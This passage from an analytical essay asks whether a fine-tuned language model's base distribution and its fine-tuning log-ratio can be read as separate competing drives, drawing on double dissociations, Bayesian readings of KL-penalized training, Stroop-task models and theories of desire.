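In emulated fine-tuning, enlarging the pretrained model mostly improved factuality, while enlarging the source of the fine-tuning mostly improved helpfulness. This resembles what neuropsychologists call a double dissociation, in which one patient with brain damage has lost one ability but kept another, and a second has the reverse pattern. Researchers long treated double dissociations as the best evidence for separate modules.

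One patient who has lost one ability but kept another isn't enough to show that the two rely on separate modules, because the lost ability may simply be more demanding. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a damaged knee that prevents running but not walking, although both depend on the knee. A second patient with the opposite pattern rules out that explanation but doesn't establish that there are two modules.

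David Plaut demonstrated this by simulation in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995). Some patients read concrete words much better than abstract ones, and others show the opposite pattern, which had suggested separate systems for the two kinds of word. Plaut trained a network without such separate systems to pronounce words by way of their meanings. Randomly removing connections from a single set in the network could produce either pattern, depending on which connections were removed.

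Malharin and colleagues repeated the test in a simpler network with only two sets of units, one for spelling and one for meaning. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each and removed 10 to 80 percent of the connections at random. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage some networks did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units harmed only concrete words disproportionately. Without being designed to, the network had evidently developed a partial division of labor between the two sets of connections.

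Double dissociations are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, although a consistent pattern across many networks is still informative. Nick Chater, a cognitive scientist, concludes that double dissociations can't serve as a general principle for discovering modules, but that data from patients can still rule out theories. Even a single dissociation can rule out a whole class of models if none of them can reproduce it.

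The results from emulated fine-tuning call for the same caution, especially because the factuality scores were uneven. Even consistent scores would only have shown that knowing facts is separable from giving people what they ask for. Both are skills, and a model can use them in the same answer.

### How many components there are

Nothing in the mathematics limits the decomposition to two parts. A developer who saves a model after each stage of training can write the finished model's log probabilities as

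log q_3(t) = log p(t) + [ log q_1(t) − log p(t) ] + [ log q_2(t) − log q_1(t) ] + [ log q_3(t) − log q_2(t) ]

where p is the pretrained model, q_1 the model after demonstrations, q_2 the model after preference tuning and q_3 the model after reinforcement learning. The sum telescopes, meaning that every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only log q_3 is left. It works just as well with a saved copy after every thousand training steps. If each component were a drive, saving more copies would give the finished model more drives without changing it.

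The starting point is arbitrary too. Before pretraining, a network's predictions are nearly uniform, so we can also write the pretrained model as a uniform distribution plus a log-ratio. The pretrained model, which seemed to be the underlying agent, then becomes another adjustment to a starting distribution.

These choices can even reverse which side a component is on. Suppose the model's chance of refusing a certain request changes during training as follows, using invented numbers.

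| Stage completed | Log odds of refusing | Chance of refusing | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | −2.0 | 12% | |
| Demonstrations | −0.5 | 38% | +1.5 |
| Preference tuning | +1.5 | 82% | +2.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | +1.0 | 73% | −0.5 |

If the pretrained model is the base, it favors complying and the log-ratio favors refusing by 3.0. If the preference-tuned model is the base instead, it favors refusing and the log-ratio favors complying by 0.5. Both descriptions are correct and produce the same final model, which refuses 73 percent of the time. Two drives in that model would not switch sides just because a researcher chose a different base.

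Training stages are natural units of a model's history, but their different objectives don't show that each stage produces a separate drive. One stage can reward several things, as when developers train for helpfulness and harmlessness together, and several stages can reward the same thing. Sternberg also allows a module to split into smaller ones, but only when an experiment finds factors that affect the smaller parts separately, and saving a copy of the model is not such an experiment.

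### One network, one set of scores

When software adds a log-ratio to a base model's scores, the addition happens at an identifiable line of code. Nobody has shown a corresponding place in an ordinary tuned model, which computes one set of scores. The experiments that combined lower layers from one version with upper layers from another suggest that fine-tuning changed processing from the early layers on.

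Tuning with LoRA comes closer to a literal sum, because it leaves the original weights unchanged. But the small matrices it adds to each layer change the model's internal states, which the original weights in later layers then process. The final scores are therefore not the base model's scores plus those of the new matrices.

The two terms are also unequal, because only the base model can write fluently by itself. Suppose that at some point in a text, fine-tuning made one token in a 50,000-token vocabulary a thousand times as likely relative to the others, without changing the others' probabilities relative to each other. Sampling from the log-ratio alone would produce that token only 2 percent of the time and a random one otherwise. The log-ratio doesn't rule out nonsense because the base model already does. Very large mixing weights lead to incoherent text for a related reason.

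The log-ratio could still be a drive even though it can't work alone. Hunger is a drive, yet it leads an animal to food only when combined with beliefs about where the food is and the ability to walk there. The log-ratio's dependence on the base model shows that it isn't a second agent, but a drive needn't be one. The imbalance is a stronger reason to doubt that the base model is a drive, because the base model supplies grammar, knowledge and every possible continuation, including refusals. If the log-ratio is like hunger, the base model is more like the rest of the animal than like a competing drive such as fear.

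### Prior and evidence

The Bayesian reading of KL-penalized training treats the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence, so the two play different roles. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 100, and a positive test is 20 times as likely in people who have it. After a positive result, the probability of disease is about 17 percent. A doctor who reaches that estimate has used both the prior and the test result, but holds a single belief rather than two competing ones.

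Korbak and colleagues also give an example in which the reward is a strict rule. If a chatbot must never curse, one can set the probability of every answer that contains a curse word to zero and rescale the rest, which keep their relative probabilities. The resulting distribution contains no tendency to curse that the rule has to suppress.

The mathematics behind this reading is sound. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which applies it to AI agents, proves again that the penalized objective and the Bayesian formula have the same optimum, and notes that the result was already known in work on control as inference. But that optimum can be called either a posterior or the best compromise between reward and a penalty. The word "evidence" is also a stretch, since a reward isn't information about any fact. Korbak and colleagues describe this evidence as what one would learn by assuming the model is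 optimal for that reward.

Their paper has its own double dissociation argument. Maximizing reward without a KL term makes a model degenerate, while some methods that aren't reinforcement learning work well by minimizing a divergence from a target distribution. They conclude that the usual recipe succeeds because it minimizes the divergence, not because it maximizes reward. But this argument is about training methods, and the alternatives don't remove the preferences, which are still part of the target distribution.

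Real training may not follow the formula closely either. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't yet explain why, in experiments, average reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

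The Bayesian reading shows that a two-term formula doesn't have to describe a conflict, though it doesn't rule out conflict in tuned models. A useful comparison is a person who has updated on a test result and remembers only the new probability. If that probability is 17 percent, they can't work out from it which prior and evidence they used, because many combinations give the same result.

### Habit and control

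The strongest reply in favor of drives comes from psychology, where researchers use nearly the same mathematics to model something people experience as conflict. In the Stroop task, a person sees the word "red" printed in blue and has to name the color of the ink. The practiced habit of reading the word slows the correct answer. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2024) models this with two neural networks. A control policy chooses the actions, and a default policy learns a simplified version of what the control policy usually does.

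Write π for the control policy, π₀ for the default policy, R for the total reward and c for the strength of the penalty. Training maximizes

E_π[ R ] − c · [ complexity of π₀ + KL(π ‖ π₀) ]

This is the penalized objective used to fine-tune language models, with the default policy in place of the base model and an added complexity term. The complexity penalty comes from random noise in the default network's connections, which discourages the network from using information it doesn't need. In the Stroop task, the default network learned to read the word and ignore both the instructions and the ink color.

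Moskovitz and colleagues treat the KL divergence between the control policy and the default policy as a measure of conflict. The divergence was highest when the word and the ink color disagreed and the task was to name the ink color. On those trials the penalty kept the control policy closer to the default, so it assigned the right answer a lower probability and took more computation cycles to respond. When the model could choose between two versions of the task, it tended to choose the one with fewer such trials, as people do.

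A second simulation resembles the effects of damage to the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in pursuing goals. The model learned to navigate to either of two goals, one of which came up more often. With the control network removed, it always went to the more common goal, whatever the instructions. The model also formed habits. The longer it had trained, the longer it kept repeating an action after the reward stopped depending on that action. Removing the default network weakened this effect.

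Some of this carries over to language models. The base model resembles a habit in that it predicts what usually comes next. Avoiding conflict also has a counterpart in training, because the objective subtracts future penalties as well as present ones. An optimal model therefore gives less probability to openings that would later lead it far from the base model, unless the reward outweighs the penalties.

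But the penalty applies during training. A tuned language model normally runs without a base model whose predictions it has to override, and without a penalty for diverging. Decoding-time methods are closer to the psychological model, which keeps both networks. An ordinary language model also does the same amount of computation for every token, so disagreement with the base model can't slow a token down the way conflict slows responses in the Stroop task. The disagreement might make the model less certain, which researchers could measure.

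The order of learning also differs. In Moskovitz and colleagues' model, the default policy learns from the control policy, as habits form from repeated deliberate actions. A language model's base is trained first and stays fixed. This is closer to the earlier models of cognitive control that had a fixed default policy, which Moskovitz and colleagues contrast with their own.

KL divergence also doesn't depend on what the policies disagree about. Raising the probability of refusing from 10% to 90% gives a KL divergence of 1.76 nats, and so does the same change in the probability of writing "colour" instead of "color". Calling a divergence a conflict therefore requires other evidence, such as the delays and avoidance that people show in the Stroop task.

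The two policies are not rival drives in the psychological model either. Moskovitz and colleagues say their model differs from most earlier ones in having no direct competition between control systems. The control policy always chooses the action, either following the default or overriding it. The default policy can also keep repeating an action that no longer earns a reward, so it need not desire anything. If the comparison holds, a base model and its tuned version are closer to a habit and a policy that overrides it than to two desires.

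### What theories of desire imply

Whether either component could be a desire depends partly on what a desire is. On a simple dispositional theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A tuned model that steers conversations toward safe answers might qualify. A log-ratio also has dispositions, since it raises the probability of refusals when added to various base models. Random noise in a model's parameters has dispositions too, since it always changes the output in some direction.

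The theory is harder to satisfy if it requires a disposition toward an outcome, pursued by whatever means are available. Someone who wants a drink will use a glass, a bottle or a tap. The log-ratio does poorly by this standard because its rankings often failed when the same content was reworded. The base model's dispositions are broad but have no constant aim, since it continues a recipe as a recipe and a threat as a threat. Its training rewarded predicting text, but it doesn't follow that the model steers toward text that is easier to predict.

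According to interpretationist theories, to have a desire is to show an overall pattern of behavior that makes best sense to an interpreter who attributes that desire. Davidson holds that an interpreter has to assume a good deal of consistency, because a belief or desire has its content only through its connections with others. This counts against dividing a mind unless there is no better way to interpret the behavior. For example, a model that refuses a certain request nine times in ten and complies once can be described as having one policy with some randomness.

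Interpretation also doesn't settle how to divide a tuned model into a base and a reward. In another essay in the same collection, Davidson notes that the same choices can fit different assignments of desires if one adjusts the beliefs to match. Similarly, a tuned model's probabilities can be factored using a uniform base, which makes the implicit reward the logarithm of the model's own probabilities. In that factorization, the base has no habit for the reward to oppose. Without the saved base model, the tuned model's behavior gives no reason to prefer the usual factorization to this one.

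Davidson might well have refused to attribute desires to such a model at all. He rejected Alan Turing's proposal that a computer thinks if its written answers pass for a person's. He argued that an interpreter can't know the answers mean anything without also observing the things in a shared world that cause them. On that view, the log-ratio isn't a desire, for reasons that have little to do with how it combines with a base model.

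In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder ties desire to learning. Roughly, wanting something for its own sake is having a representation of it that acts as a reward by driving a particular kind of learning. In people, Schroeder associates this role with the brain's dopamine system. On this theory, dispositions to act and feelings of pleasure are typical effects of desire, but desire does not consist in them.

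In ordinary fine-tuning, the reward comes from outside the language model and stops when training does. The log-ratio reflects the effects of that learning, as a strong arm reflects past exercise, so it isn't a desire on Schroeder's theory. The base model's predictions don't act as a reward either.

Direct on-policy distillation comes closest. It trained a larger model using the log-ratio between two small models, which functioned as a reward. But the larger model did not represent anything as rewarding. Two other networks scored its tokens, so a defender of the theory could say that the reward belonged to the training program, not to the learner.

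### Looking inside a single tuned model

Evidence for two drives would have to come from a tuned model running without its base. Suppose researchers suspect that one internal state pushes the model to comply with dangerous requests and another pushes it to refuse. They could train a probe to read each state and find a way to strengthen or weaken each one while the model runs. They could then apply Sternberg's test with a separate measure for each state, in which strengthening either state should change its own probe's reading but not the other's.

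Behavior alone could not show whether the components are competing drives. If one intervention raises the log odds of refusing by 2, another lowers them by 1, and both together raise them by 1, the effects add up as expected from two drives. But a single internal variable, such as an overall inclination to refuse, would give the same result if one intervention raised it and the other lowered it. The probes can distinguish these cases because, with a single variable, any intervention that raises the reading for refusal should lower the reading for compliance.

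If the components are competing drives, the suppressed one should also remain active while the other prevails, as a person who refuses to drink is still thirsty. Moskovitz and colleagues cite similar evidence from brain imaging, in which regions associated with detecting conflict were active when people overrode a tempting but wrong answer. In a language model, the state that favors complying should still be measurable during a firm refusal. Weakening the state behind the refusal should then produce attempts to reach the same outcome in different words or by different steps, not just more random output.

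Existing results don't show that separable components are competing drives. The trained model in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* kept an ability it rarely used, but researchers had to supply the opening of a solution to bring it out. The ability would look more like a drive if the model had kept returning to those solutions on its own.

Two controls would make a positive result more convincing. The first is to run the same tests on a model whose fine-tuning changed only its spelling. If "color" and "colour" also have separate, persistent and opposed internal states, the tests detect something more general than drives. The second is to run the tests on the base model, which may already represent both the pull to comply and the pull to refuse, because pretraining texts are full of people who want incompatible things. Fine-tuning might then have changed only the relative strength of the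 two pulls. In that case the tuned model would have two drives, but neither would correspond to the base model or to the log-ratio.
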